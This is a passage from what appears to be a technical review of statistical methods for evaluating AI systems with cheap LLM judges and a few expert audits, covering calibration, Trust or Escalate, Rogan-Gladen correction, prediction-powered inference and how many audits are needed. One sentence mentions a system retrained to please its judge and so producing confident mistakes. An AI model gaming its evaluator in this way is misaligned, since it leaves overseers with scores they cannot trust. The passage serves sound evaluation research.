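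The Brier score does penalise that. If experts pass 80% of answers, predicting 80% every time gives a Brier score of 0.16, and the two-grade judge described above would get 0.106 after calibration. By ordinary sampling theory, the 0.106 estimate has a margin of error of about 0.03 with 200 labels and 0.04 with 100. That is precise enough to show that this judge is useful, but often not to choose between two calibration methods. Comparing both methods on the same cases helps, since some of the noise affects them equally.

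With so few labels, it seems best to report the cross-fitted Brier score next to a constant prediction's score, with an interval for the difference, and to use the reliability diagram only to look for large errors.

### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan tested calibration on a much larger set of labels. They sent 4,961 prompts to five systems: Llama 3.3 70B, a copy of it with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to give unhelpful answers. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, as the judge, and GPT-5's quality scores, from 0 to 100, as the expensive label in place of human verdicts. The results therefore show how well one language model's scores can predict another's. Both models come from OpenAI, and predicting human experts' verdicts could well be harder.

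Because GPT-5 had scored everything, the researchers could hide most of its labels, calibrate on the rest and compare their estimates with the full set. They did this 50 times for each combination of prompt and label counts. When they used all the prompts and kept labels for 5% of them, about 250, the calibrated scores put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order. The average across all combinations was 94%.

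However, the uncalibrated scores already ranked 90.9% of pairs correctly on average, so calibration improved the ranking only modestly. Isotonic regression on the score alone raised the average to 91.8%, and adding answer length raised it to 94.4%. Ranking these systems was also fairly easy, since four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful system.

Calibration made a much bigger difference to the estimates of how good each system was. The typical error fell from about 8 points on the 100-point scale to a little over 2. The error was slightly larger when length was included. These figures leave out the unhelpful system, where calibration failed the researchers' own check.

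The confidence intervals, which had 0% coverage on the raw scores, improved the most. Calibrating the scores but treating the calibration function as exact raised coverage to between 15% and 52%, depending on the number of prompts and labels. Coverage was still very poor because these intervals ignored the uncertainty in a function learned from few labels. The researchers reached about 95% by refitting the function on up to 2,000 random resamples of the data and correcting for its average error on labelled cases held out of the fit.

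### Sending uncertain cases to experts

Evaluators can accept a proxy's verdict when its confidence is high and send the other cases to an expert. To do this safely, they need to know how often the high-confidence verdicts agree with human ones.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses judges that choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The user picks a target for agreement with people, such as 90%, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. The method guarantees the target within that risk. It starts with the strictest confidence threshold and moves down. At each threshold, it counts the disagreements among the labelled cases above it and computes an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops before the bound exceeds 10%, the most disagreement the target allows.

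Here is an invented search on 200 audited cases.

| Confidence threshold | Audited cases above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.90 | 90 | 4 | 4.4% | 8.7% |
| 0.85 | 120 | 9 | 7.5% | 11.6% |

The method would choose 0.90. An evaluator who looked only at the observed rate would go down to 0.85, where the true disagreement rate could easily be above 10%. Jung and colleagues tried that shortcut on summaries of Reddit posts, with 500 labelled cases for calibration. Depending on the judge, it met the 90% target in only 48% to 79% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Their method met it in 90.8%, in line with the 10% risk they allowed.

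The guarantee holds even if the judge's confidence is inaccurate, but the judge can then decide fewer cases. The judges were badly overconfident. On one set of chatbot answers, the probabilities that GPT-4 Turbo assigned to its own choices had an expected calibration error of 0.217. The researchers reduced this to 0.095 by showing the model examples of five annotators' choices, asking it to predict each annotator's choice, and averaging the results.

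Even so, the method decided only 55.7% of the summary comparisons at the 90% target. It passed uncertain cases from a cheap model to stronger ones, and gave no verdict if those were uncertain too. An evaluator could easily add a step that sends the undecided cases to experts. With 10,000 cases at fifteen minutes each, experts would then need about 1,100 hours, compared with 2,500 for reading everything. They would also get the harder cases. In a separate check on chatbot answers, people agreed with the majority 90% of the time on cases the method decided and 82% on those it left undecided.

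Strict targets need a lot of labels. To guarantee 90% agreement with at most a 10% risk that the guarantee fails, an evaluator needs at least 22 confident cases without a single disagreement. Guaranteeing 99% agreement at the same risk takes at least 230 such cases, more than the whole audited sample in the example.

A judge that passes every answer can also meet an agreement target if most answers are good. For a safety audit, it would therefore be better to set a separate limit on the share of confident passes that an expert would fail.

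The human labels in these experiments were annotators' preferences between two answers, not expert verdicts. The same mathematics applies to both, but it assumes that the labelled cases and the new ones are independent draws from the same population. Jung and colleagues tested a violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and applying the threshold to answers from others. The method still met its 85% target in 91% of the splits, but it decided 55.4% of the cases instead of 63.2%. This result is encouraging for a switch between ordinary chatbots, but it is much weaker evidence about a system retrained to please the judge, since such training could produce confident mistakes.

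## Estimating the overall pass rate from many scores and few audits

A developer deciding whether to release a system usually needs the overall pass rate θ more than a verdict on each answer. In the running example, an LLM judge has passed 80% of 10,000 answers, and experts have audited a random 200 of them. The Rogan-Gladen estimator uses the audits to measure the judge's error rates, then corrects the 80% for those errors. Prediction-powered inference starts from the pass rate the experts found on the 200 answers and adjusts it using the judge's scores. Both methods estimate θ, but one can be far more precise than the other.

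### Working back from the judge's errors

A judge passes some good answers and some bad ones. A share θ of the answers are good, and it passes a fraction q1 of those. The remaining 1 − θ are bad, and it passes a fraction 1 − q0 of those. The scored pass rate is therefore

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

If an automated scorer has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, a system with 60% good answers would get a scored pass rate of 66%, made up of 54% from good answers and 12% from bad answers passed by mistake.

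Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − q0) + θ(q1 + q0 − 1), a straight line whose slope is Youden's J. Here J is 0.60, so a ten-point increase in the true pass rate raises the judge's pass rate by only six points. Lee and colleagues point out that the direction of the error depends on θ. This judge overrates any system whose true pass rate is below 75% and underrates any system above it. At exactly 75%, it rejects 7.5 good answers and accepts 7.5 bad ones in every 100, so the errors cancel and the raw score is correct.

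Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the example, the estimate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.50/0.60, or 83.3%. It would have been negative if the judge had passed fewer than 30% of the answers, and over 100% if the judge had passed more than 90%. Either result would mean that the error rates don't fit the data, perhaps only because of sampling error.

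The correction would be very precise if the error rates were known exactly, but they are estimated from the 200 audits. A typical sample would contain about 167 good answers and 33 bad ones. If ordinary sampling error led to a sensitivity estimate of 0.87 instead of 0.90, the estimated pass rate would rise from 83.3% to 87.7%.

Lee and colleagues give the variance of the estimate, which combines three sources of error. With n1 good and n0 bad answers among the audited cases, and N cases that have only a score, it is approximately

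[p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/n0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/n1] / J²

The first term, the uncertainty in the scored pass rate, contributes only 3% of the total here because the judge has scored 9,800 unaudited answers. The uncertainty in the specificity contributes about 31%, and the uncertainty in the sensitivity about 66%. Together, the three terms would give a 95% margin of 4.7 points, but the formula divides their sum by J², which widens the margin to 7.8 points.

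That margin assumes a large sample. For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data used to estimate each error rate. In the example, this widens the margin slightly, to 8.0 points.

Using only the 200 expert verdicts would give a margin of error of 5.2 points, so the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate here than ignoring the judge's 10,000 scores.

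The correction doesn't clearly beat the raw score in this case. The raw score is 3.3 points too low, while the corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.0 points. The corrected estimate would be closer in about 60% of samples, but its larger misses give it a higher mean squared error. Fiedler notes that epidemiologists reported in 2003 that a correction can increase the mean squared error. The raw score still isn't a good choice. It does well here only because the true pass rate of 83.3% is close to 75%, where the judge's errors cancel out. If the true pass rate were 50%, the raw score would be ten points too high. An evaluator couldn't tell from the raw score which of these cases applied.

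### Adjusting the audited pass rate

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It uses the judge's scores to correct for a random sample that is slightly easier or harder than the rest of the cases. The experts can't detect this because they read only the sample, but the judge has scored every case. If the judge passes a smaller share of the audited answers than of the others, the audited sample was probably a bit harder than average, and the experts' pass rate is probably a bit below the overall rate.

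The estimate is

audited pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other cases − judge's pass rate on the audited cases)

λ determines how much of the difference in the judge's scores to carry over. Including the audited cases in the judge's pass rate has little effect when they are such a small part of the total.

Suppose experts pass 160 of the 200 audited answers, or 80%. The judge passes 144 of those 160 and 12 of the 40 that experts fail, so it passes 78% of the audited sample. It passes 80% of the unaudited answers. Original PPI sets λ to 1, so it adds the full two-point difference to the experts' 80% and estimates a pass rate of 82%. Correcting the judge's 80% for its average error on the audited sample, where its pass rate was two points too low, gives the same result.

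The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ if the audited cases are drawn at random. The judge's pass rates on the audited and unaudited cases are then equal on average, so the adjustment averages zero over repeated samples and affects only how much the estimate varies.

PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the variance smallest. Carrying over more of the difference cancels more of the sample's bad luck, but it also brings in more of the judge's own noise. The variance is

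θ(1 − θ)/n + λ²·p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λ·C/n

where C is the covariance between the judge's grades and the experts' verdicts, a measure of how much they move together. For pass/fail grades, C equals θ(1 − θ)J. The best value is λ = C/(p(1 − p)) × N/(N + n).

The first factor is how much a pass from the judge raises the chance of a pass from an expert. With a true pass rate of 83.3%, experts would pass about 94% of the answers that the judge passes and 42% of those it fails, a difference of 0.52. The second factor reduces this to 0.51 because the unaudited cases are also only a sample.

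If the judge's grades are unrelated to the experts' verdicts, C is zero and so is the best λ, so there is no adjustment and the estimate is just the audited pass rate. The Rogan-Gladen estimator is undefined in this case because it divides by J, which is zero for a useless judge. In practice, evaluators have to estimate λ from the audited sample. For a useless judge, the estimated λ won't be exactly zero, and with very few audits this adds some noise and a little bias to the pass-rate estimate.

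When the audited sample supplies the error rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimate has the same form, with 1/J in place of λ. In the example, it adds 1.67 points for every point of difference between the judge's pass rates. The last column of the table gives the number of randomly chosen audits needed to match each method's precision without a judge.

| Method | Share of the difference carried over | Estimate from the invented sample | 95% margin | Equivalent number of audits |
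|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 0 | 80% | ±5.2 points | 200 |
| PPI++ | 0.51 | 81% | ±4.3 points | 288 |
| PPI | 1 | 82% | ±5.1 points | 205 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 83.3% | ±7.8 points | 88 |

If the judge's true sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.70, the estimates from all four methods centre on 83.3% over many repeated audits. Rogan-Gladen gives exactly 83.3% in the invented sample only because the error rates in that sample exactly match the true ones, which would rarely happen in a real sample.

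The margins in the table follow from how the variance depends on λ. The variance falls as λ rises from 0 to 0.51, then increases, and at 1.02 it equals the variance from the audits alone. PPI's λ is just below 1.02. Rogan-Gladen's is far above it, so small differences between the samples change its estimate too much.

The improvement from PPI++ depends on r, the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' verdicts, which is 0.56 here. With many more scores than audits, PPI++ multiplies the margin of error by about √(1 − r²), or 0.83, reducing it from 5.2 points to 4.3. Getting the same reduction without PPI++ would take 88 extra audits, so the gain is useful, but it is modest for a judge that catches 70% of bad answers.

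### The efficient estimator

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, asked what the most precise possible estimate would be. They used the influence function, a statistical tool that describes how much each observation moves an estimate. The efficient influence function has the smallest variance of those possible for a given problem, so in large samples an estimator built on it is as precise as the data allow.

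The resulting method has two steps. The first uses a calibration function f, learned from the audited sample, to predict the expert verdict from each score, and averages these predictions over all cases. The second adds f's average error (expert verdict minus prediction) on the audited cases. This removes the bias, so an inaccurate f makes the estimate less precise but not wrong on average.

For pass/fail grades, f has only two values, 92% and 36% in the invented sample. The judge passes 80% of all answers, so the estimate is 0.80 × 92% + 0.20 × 36%, or about 81%. PPI++ gives the same result. Chen and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent in large samples when the grades are pass/fail. This is because PPI++ in effect fits a line to the relation between score and verdict, and any two points lie on a line.

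The efficient estimator can improve on a straight-line fit when the score has more than two values. For example, experts might reject nearly every answer scoring below 60 and accept nearly every one above 80, a pattern that a straight line fits poorly. In a simulation with three-level ratings, Chen and colleagues made the relation between rating and true value increasingly curved. Every method except the raw average produced valid intervals, and the methods that allowed f to be nonlinear had the narrowest ones. When the relation was linear, the methods were indistinguishable.

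The function f can also use features of the case, such as answer length, and Chen and colleagues give a formula for this. Landesberg and Narayan's two-stage calibration works in much the same way, correcting for its average error on held-out labelled cases. But with only 100 or 200 audits, the large-sample theory is a weak argument for making f complicated.

### The case for each method

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. The table suggests this is because Rogan-Gladen's λ is always at least as far above the best value as PPI's. The best λ is less than the difference between two probabilities, so it can't be more than 1. PPI uses a λ of 1, and Rogan-Gladen uses 1/J, which can't be less than 1.

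Their simulations used samples of 2,000 cases with 1%, 5% or 10% labelled, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. PPI++ and the efficient estimator typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When the judge was right on only 60% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of the best methods.

They also used public votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same pairs of answers. For each comparison, the researchers kept 10% of the human votes as labels, or roughly 40 to 50, and hid the rest. Over 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals from PPI++ had an average width of 27 to 30 percentage points and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but at 76 to 96 points wide, they were too wide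 to be useful.

The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to use the votes without the judge. By rough arithmetic, 41 to 49 votes alone would give a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the intervals from PPI++. That suggests these judges added little or nothing, which is plausible because some were barely better than chance. In the comparison with Qwen3-235B, J was as low as 0.14 for both judges. PPI++ should do no worse than the votes alone when there are many of them, but here there were fewer than 50.

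The conference summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (ICML 2026) describes the PPI approach as often, though not always, more reliable. In another ICML 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues argue that there are exceptions because PPI needs the audited cases to be representative of the others. Audited samples often aren't, because people collect them to study the judge's mistakes or reuse them from earlier batches.

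Suppose an evaluator builds an audited sample from 100 good answers and 100 bad ones to measure both error rates well. The judge passes 60% of this sample and 80% of the system's actual answers. PPI adds the 20-point difference to the sample's true pass rate of 50% and gives 70%, while PPI++ gives about 62%. Both are far too low because they use that 50% as evidence about the system, although the evaluator chose it. Rogan-Gladen takes only the error rates from the sample and still gives 83.3%.

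Lee and colleagues show the same thing in simulations. They held the true pass rate at 50% and varied the share of good answers in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. PPI was biased whenever that share differed from 50%, but Rogan-Gladen was not.

This robustness depends on the judge having the same error rates on both sets of answers. If the evaluator's 100 bad answers are more blatant than the system's usual failures, the measured specificity might be 0.85 when the true value is 0.70, and the estimate rises to 86.7%. As a partial remedy when error rates vary with a known feature such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring them separately for short and long answers, correcting each group's pass rate and averaging the results.

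PPI++ is the better choice when the audited cases are a random draw from the batch under evaluation. Rogan-Gladen makes sense when the audited sample has a different mix of good and bad answers than the batch and there is good reason to believe the judge's error rates carry over. If an evaluator chose the audited cases with known probabilities, weighting them accordingly can make PPI usable.

Lee and colleagues also work out when Rogan-Gladen beats using the same human labels for a direct estimate. With a random audited sample and an almost unlimited number of scores, their condition amounts to a correlation between grades and verdicts above about 0.71. The judge in the running example has a correlation of 0.56, which is too low. Even a judge that is right on 90% of good answers and 90% of bad ones meets the condition only if the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%.

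None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. Whether a judge is good enough therefore depends heavily on the task, and people's votes on open-ended chat are particularly hard to predict. Fiedler recommends reporting J with a confidence interval before relying on any correction. When J is low, he advises treating all the estimates with more caution instead of just switching estimators.

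### When the error rates are uncertain

An evaluator without an audited sample may still have a rough idea of how good the judge is. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity is between 0.60 and 0.80. With a scored pass rate of 80%, the true pass rate could then be anywhere from 73% to 92%. Scoring another million answers wouldn't narrow this range, because it comes from uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

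Two methods keep track of this uncertainty about the error rates, but both use audited cases to limit it.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a certification test of whether a system's failure rate is below a set limit. The test first calculates what share of answers the judge would reject from a system exactly at the limit. With a limit of 25%, the judge would wrongly reject 7.5% of all answers and rightly reject 17.5%, for a total of 25%. This total equals the limit only because the judge's errors cancel at this rate. The test then sets a threshold below the calculated share to allow for chance in the scores and for error in the judge's estimated error rates. The system passes if the share of answers the judge rejects is below that threshold.

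In the running example, accepting a 5% risk of certifying a system exactly at the limit gives a threshold of 20.6%. The judge rejected 20% of the answers, so the system narrowly passes. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the threshold would be 24.3% and the system would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap, and it arises because the judge's error rates are estimated from only 200 audits.

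A test on the expert verdicts alone would be more decisive here. It requires a failure rate below 20.0% among the 200 audited answers, and a typical sample would have a rate of 16.7%. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which their test beats direct testing, and those conditions require a better judge than this one.

They also concede that tests based on PPI were better at recognising systems that really were below the limit. They accept this because their method gives the judge's error rates, which help in choosing a judge. That is a fair reason to measure the error rates but a weaker one for using the less powerful test, since the error rates can be estimated from the same audits whichever test is used.

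*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood estimation to find the failure rate and both error rates together, choosing the combination that makes the observed verdicts and scores most likely. Chen and colleagues show that this method is equivalent to the efficient estimator in large samples. Shen and colleagues also limit how far the error rates can move.

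The limits come from the audited sample. For example, if the judge has caught 23 of 33 bad answers, the method restricts the specificity to roughly 60% to 77%. This is a 75% credible interval, meaning the true value has a 75% probability of being in that range, given the data and a neutral starting assumption. The range narrows as the number of audits grows.

A 75% interval will miss the true value fairly often, and when it does, the limits push the estimate in the wrong direction. Shen and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for less variance. Across their experiments, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods that treat all cases alike, which makes the typical error at most about 5% smaller.

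A version that groups the cases by the judge's confidence and estimates the error rates separately in each group did better, with a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than that of the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. This version might be useful to a developer comparing many internal versions of a system, but a regulator probably shouldn't rely on it, because a deliberately biased estimate is a poor basis for an interval that has to contain the true pass rate 95% of the time.

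### Thirty annotated searches

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) applied PPI to search engines at Amazon to estimate precision, the share of the top results for a search that are relevant. People label one result at a time, but precision is a property of the whole search. A language model estimates the probability that each result is relevant, and these probabilities give an expected precision for the search. PPI++ then compares the expected values with the ones based on human labels.

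In a later summary, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) reports a test on a public dataset of shopping searches. The test combined 30 human-annotated searches with 60,000 judged only by a language model, and measured the precision of the top four results.

| Data used | Standard error (points) | Cost of the model's judgments |
|---|---|---|
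| 30 annotated searches | 4.45 | none |
| The same, plus Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | $79 |
| The same, plus Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | $946 |

With Sonnet, the 30 annotated searches were about as informative as 49 would have been without a model, and with Haiku they were about as informative as 40. Sonnet therefore saved roughly nine more annotations than Haiku for an extra $867, which is poor value unless annotators are very expensive.

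Most of that money was also unnecessary. Divekar found that 3,000 model-judged searches gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000. At the same price per search, 3,000 Sonnet judgments would cost about $47. With more than a hundred scores for every human label, nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the 30 annotated searches.

The summary also lists a bias of 0.29 points for Haiku, 0.70 for Sonnet and 1.04 for the annotated searches alone. The average of a random sample has no bias, so the last figure probably reflects chance in the experiment. Haiku's apparent advantage may well be due to chance too.

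In a live search system, the method compared two new versions with the existing one, using 8,400 model judgments and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. A later experiment on real customers confirmed its ranking of all three. The winning version raised daily sales by 4.07%. The uncorrected model scores could not separate the versions, which Divekar attributes to an upward bias that inflated all three scores by similar amounts. But an equal upward shift alone wouldn't hide a difference. A judge with a low J would, because its scores understate every real difference between systems. The result is encouraging, but it is a single comparison of three versions, which a random guess would order correctly one time in six.

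## How many audits are needed and which cases to choose

With unlimited scored cases, n audits give an estimate about as precise as n/(1 − r²) audits would without a judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' verdicts. The judge in the running example has an r² of about 0.31, so 200 audits with it give about the same precision as 290 without it.

The formula works because the scores account for a share r² of the variation in the verdicts, and averaging over thousands of scores removes nearly all the uncertainty from that share. The uncertainty from the remaining 1 − r² shrinks only when experts read more answers. To find how many audits a given margin of error requires, an evaluator can calculate the number needed without an automated judge and multiply it by 1 − r². The last column of the table gives the results for a system with a true pass rate of 83.3%.

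| Correlation r | r² | What 200 audits are worth | Audits for a margin of ±3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no judge) | 0 | 200 | 593 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 220 | 540 |
| 0.56 (running example) | 0.31 | 291 | 408 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 392 | 302 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1,053 | 113 |

A correlation of 0.7 roughly doubles the value of the audits, but a correlation of 0.3 adds only 10%.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends this kind of planning before collecting labels, and treats the scores and the audits as two stages of one sample. In the classical theory of such samples, the best number of scores per audit is √(c × r²/(1 − r²)), where c is the cost of an audit divided by the cost of a score. If an audit costs as much as 5,000 scores, the judge in the example should score about 48 cases per expert audit, close to the actual ratio of 50.

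Evaluators also have to estimate r from audits. By a rough calculation, an estimate of 0.56 from 200 audits is compatible with a true value between 0.46 and 0.65, so those 200 audits could be worth between 250 and 345.

### A ceiling on the savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the system it grades can reduce the number of expert audits needed by at most half, however many cases it scores.

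The theorem assumes that the judge and the experts both give pass/fail verdicts, that the audited cases are a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased and does not use features such as answer length. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the system answers correctly.

Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge grades 10 of the 100 wrongly. If the judge catches all 10 bad answers, its 10 mistakes are all false alarms, so half of the 20 answers it rejects are good. If it catches only six bad answers, four of its mistakes are misses and six are false alarms, so half of the 12 answers it rejects are good. Half of the rejected answers are good whenever the judge makes as many mistakes as the system, and the share is higher if the judge makes more. The judge's r² is 0.44 in the first case and 0.24 in the second,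 so 200 audits would be worth 360 in the first and 264 in the second.

The judge in the running example agrees with the experts on 86.7% of answers, slightly more than the 83.3% the system gets right, so this form of the theorem doesn't cover it. A more general version applies, in which the ceiling rises from 2 to 2/e if the judge makes a fraction e as many mistakes as the system. Here e is 0.8, so the ceiling is 2.5, but the actual gain is only 1.45.

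The experiments also showed gains below the ceiling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored against an answer key, the value of the labels doubled only when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot answers, GPT-4's judgments nearly doubled it for some models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of pass/fail grades helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain slightly exceeded a factor of two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

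These models are old, but the ceiling is a mathematical result and applies to any judge that meets the conditions. Whether a judge meets them depends mainly on whether grading is as hard as the task itself, and grading is often easier. Finding a security hole may take days, while confirming that a proposed attack works may take minutes. Dorner and colleagues accept that judges can save more than half of the labels on such tasks, or where developers have plenty of data to train a specialised grader.

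High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of audits needed, because at any agreement rate below 100%, its grades can be uncorrelated with the experts' verdicts. It also doesn't guarantee that raw scores will rank systems correctly. A judge that agrees with experts on 85% of answers can score one system up to 15 points too high and another up to 15 points too low, so only a gap of more than 30 points guarantees the correct order. Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge grades yes/no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own, and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus others. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

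### Ways around the ceiling

A more sophisticated correction of the same pass/fail grades won't help. Dorner and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator under their assumptions, and Chen and colleagues reach a matching conclusion for large samples.

Adding more judges also helps less than expected, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine on three datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, and on a set of preference judgments. The nine carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. A standard formula for the effective number of judges is k/(1 + (k − 1)c), where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges, an average correlation of 0.4 reduces the effective number to 2.1. A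 unanimous verdict is a poor reason to skip an audit, because when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Using features of the case is more promising. Suppose a judge grades short answers well, but tends to pass bad long answers and fail good ones. The two patterns can cancel out, leaving zero overall correlation between the judge's scores and the experts', so PPI++ with a single weight would ignore the judge. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, propose finding the region where a proxy, such as the judge's score, is informative and using it only there. In their mathematical example, the overall correlation is zero, but using the proxy on half of the cases reduces the variance by up to 16%. A calibration function that included the relevant feature would do better in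 that example, because the feature itself predicts the outcome. In practice, it is hard to learn from only 200 audits where a judge is reliable.

### Comparing two systems

A developer choosing between two systems needs to estimate the difference in their quality. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the relevant correlation is then between score differences. For each input, they subtract one system's human score from the other's, and do the same with the automated scores. The squared correlation between these two differences is roughly the share of human annotation that the automated metric saves. The average of this squared correlation over all pairs of systems is the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A metric with a ratio of 0.4 gives the same precision with about 40% fewer annotated inputs.

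Ranking metrics this way can put a different metric first than ranking them by agreement with people. A metric that only measures how hard a sentence is to translate would correlate with human scores for every translation system, since they all do worse on hard sentences. But the difficulty is the same for both systems being compared, so it cancels out of the difference between their scores, and the metric saves no annotation. A metric that consistently scores the worse translation higher would save annotation, because the correction can use a negative correlation just as well as a positive one.

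On six datasets from WMT, a series of machine-translation competitions, the saving ratio separated metrics more clearly and ranked them more consistently than existing measures that compare whole systems. Testing both systems on the same inputs was also generally more efficient than testing them on different ones. The translation ratios may not hold for medical or security audits, but anyone with labels for both systems on the same inputs can calculate their own.

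### Very small audited samples

The formulas so far assume a reasonably large audited sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to find which intervals and tests work with fewer than 100 cases, and built the results into a package, evalstats. The package reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo found it hardest to control false positives while still detecting real differences when there were about 15 labels.

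Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for small samples. The bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the audited cases and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. Suppose experts audit 20 answers from a system with a true pass rate of 95%. There is a 36% chance that all 20 pass. If they do, every resample has a pass rate of 100%, so the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate at most 64% of the time. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, has the same flaw.

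To keep PPI++ stable with few labels, evalstats shrinks the judge's estimated weight towards a less noisy value. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the running example falls between these thresholds. They seem sensible, since an r² of 0.2 gives 200 audits the precision of only 250, and the uncertainty in the weight can cancel much of that gain.

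Testing raw judge scores for significance can be much worse than having too few labels. Suppose experts would pass 83.3% of the answers from each of two systems, but the judge's specificity is 0.70 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. The judge passes 80% of the first system's answers and 81.7% of the second's. With 10,000 answers from each, that difference is three standard errors, so the second system would appear better in an ordinary significance test, with a p-value of about 0.003. Scoring more answers would lower the p-value without correcting the error.

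Arawjo found that, for many numeric measures of agreement, the risk of such false positives peaks when agreement is "almost perfect". This is probably because a small, consistent bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when the judge is less noisy.

### Rare failures

If experts find no failures in 200 random audits, the true failure rate could still be near 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of 200 passes in a row is about 5%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n audits without a failure is about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 audits, or 750 hours of expert time at fifteen minutes each. If one of the audited answers is a failure, about 4,700 audits are needed.

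Even a good system can easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, there is a 78% chance that 3,000 audits will contain at least one failure. If its rate is 0.01%, the chance is still 26%. A developer who plans for exactly 3,000 audits is therefore relying on the system being much safer than the limit requires.

When only 0.1% of answers are failures, judge scores add almost nothing to a random sample. Even a judge that is right on 99% of good answers and 99% of bad ones would raise about ten false alarms for every real failure it caught. Its r² would be only 0.09, so 200 audits combined with its scores would give about as precise an estimate as 220 audits alone. The theorem of Dorner and colleagues covers this case, since the judge makes ten times as many mistakes as the system.

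Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that rarer errors make AI systems harder to audit in another way. The preprint, by a single independent author, studies calibration error (the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy), not the pass rate. With m labelled cases, the typical error in estimating this gap is of order (Lε/m)^(1/3), where ε is the model's error rate and L limits how sharply the gap can change between nearby confidence levels. Wang proves that no method can do better on randomly chosen cases, except possibly by a logarithmic factor.

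Because of the cube root, halving the estimate's error takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times for a pass rate. A lower model error rate makes the estimate more precise in absolute terms, but not relative to that error rate. With L equal to 1, measuring the gap to within the model's error rate ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, which is 100 for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and 10,000 for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

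Wang also derives a threshold at m × ε ≈ 1. With far fewer labelled cases than this, the sample will probably contain no errors, and no method can detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate. For a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time, the threshold is about 1,000 cases. If the evaluator can choose which confidence levels to test, the rate improves to √(ε/m) and no longer depends on L. Experiments with three models on MMLU, with labels from its answer key, roughly matched this prediction.

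The paper's claim that evaluation without labels gives no information about calibration should be treated more cautiously. The proof compares two hypothetical models with identical answers and stated confidence, only one of which is well calibrated. Nobody could tell them apart without knowing which answers are right. This worst-case bound shows that label-free methods can't guarantee a good estimate, not that they are useless on real models.

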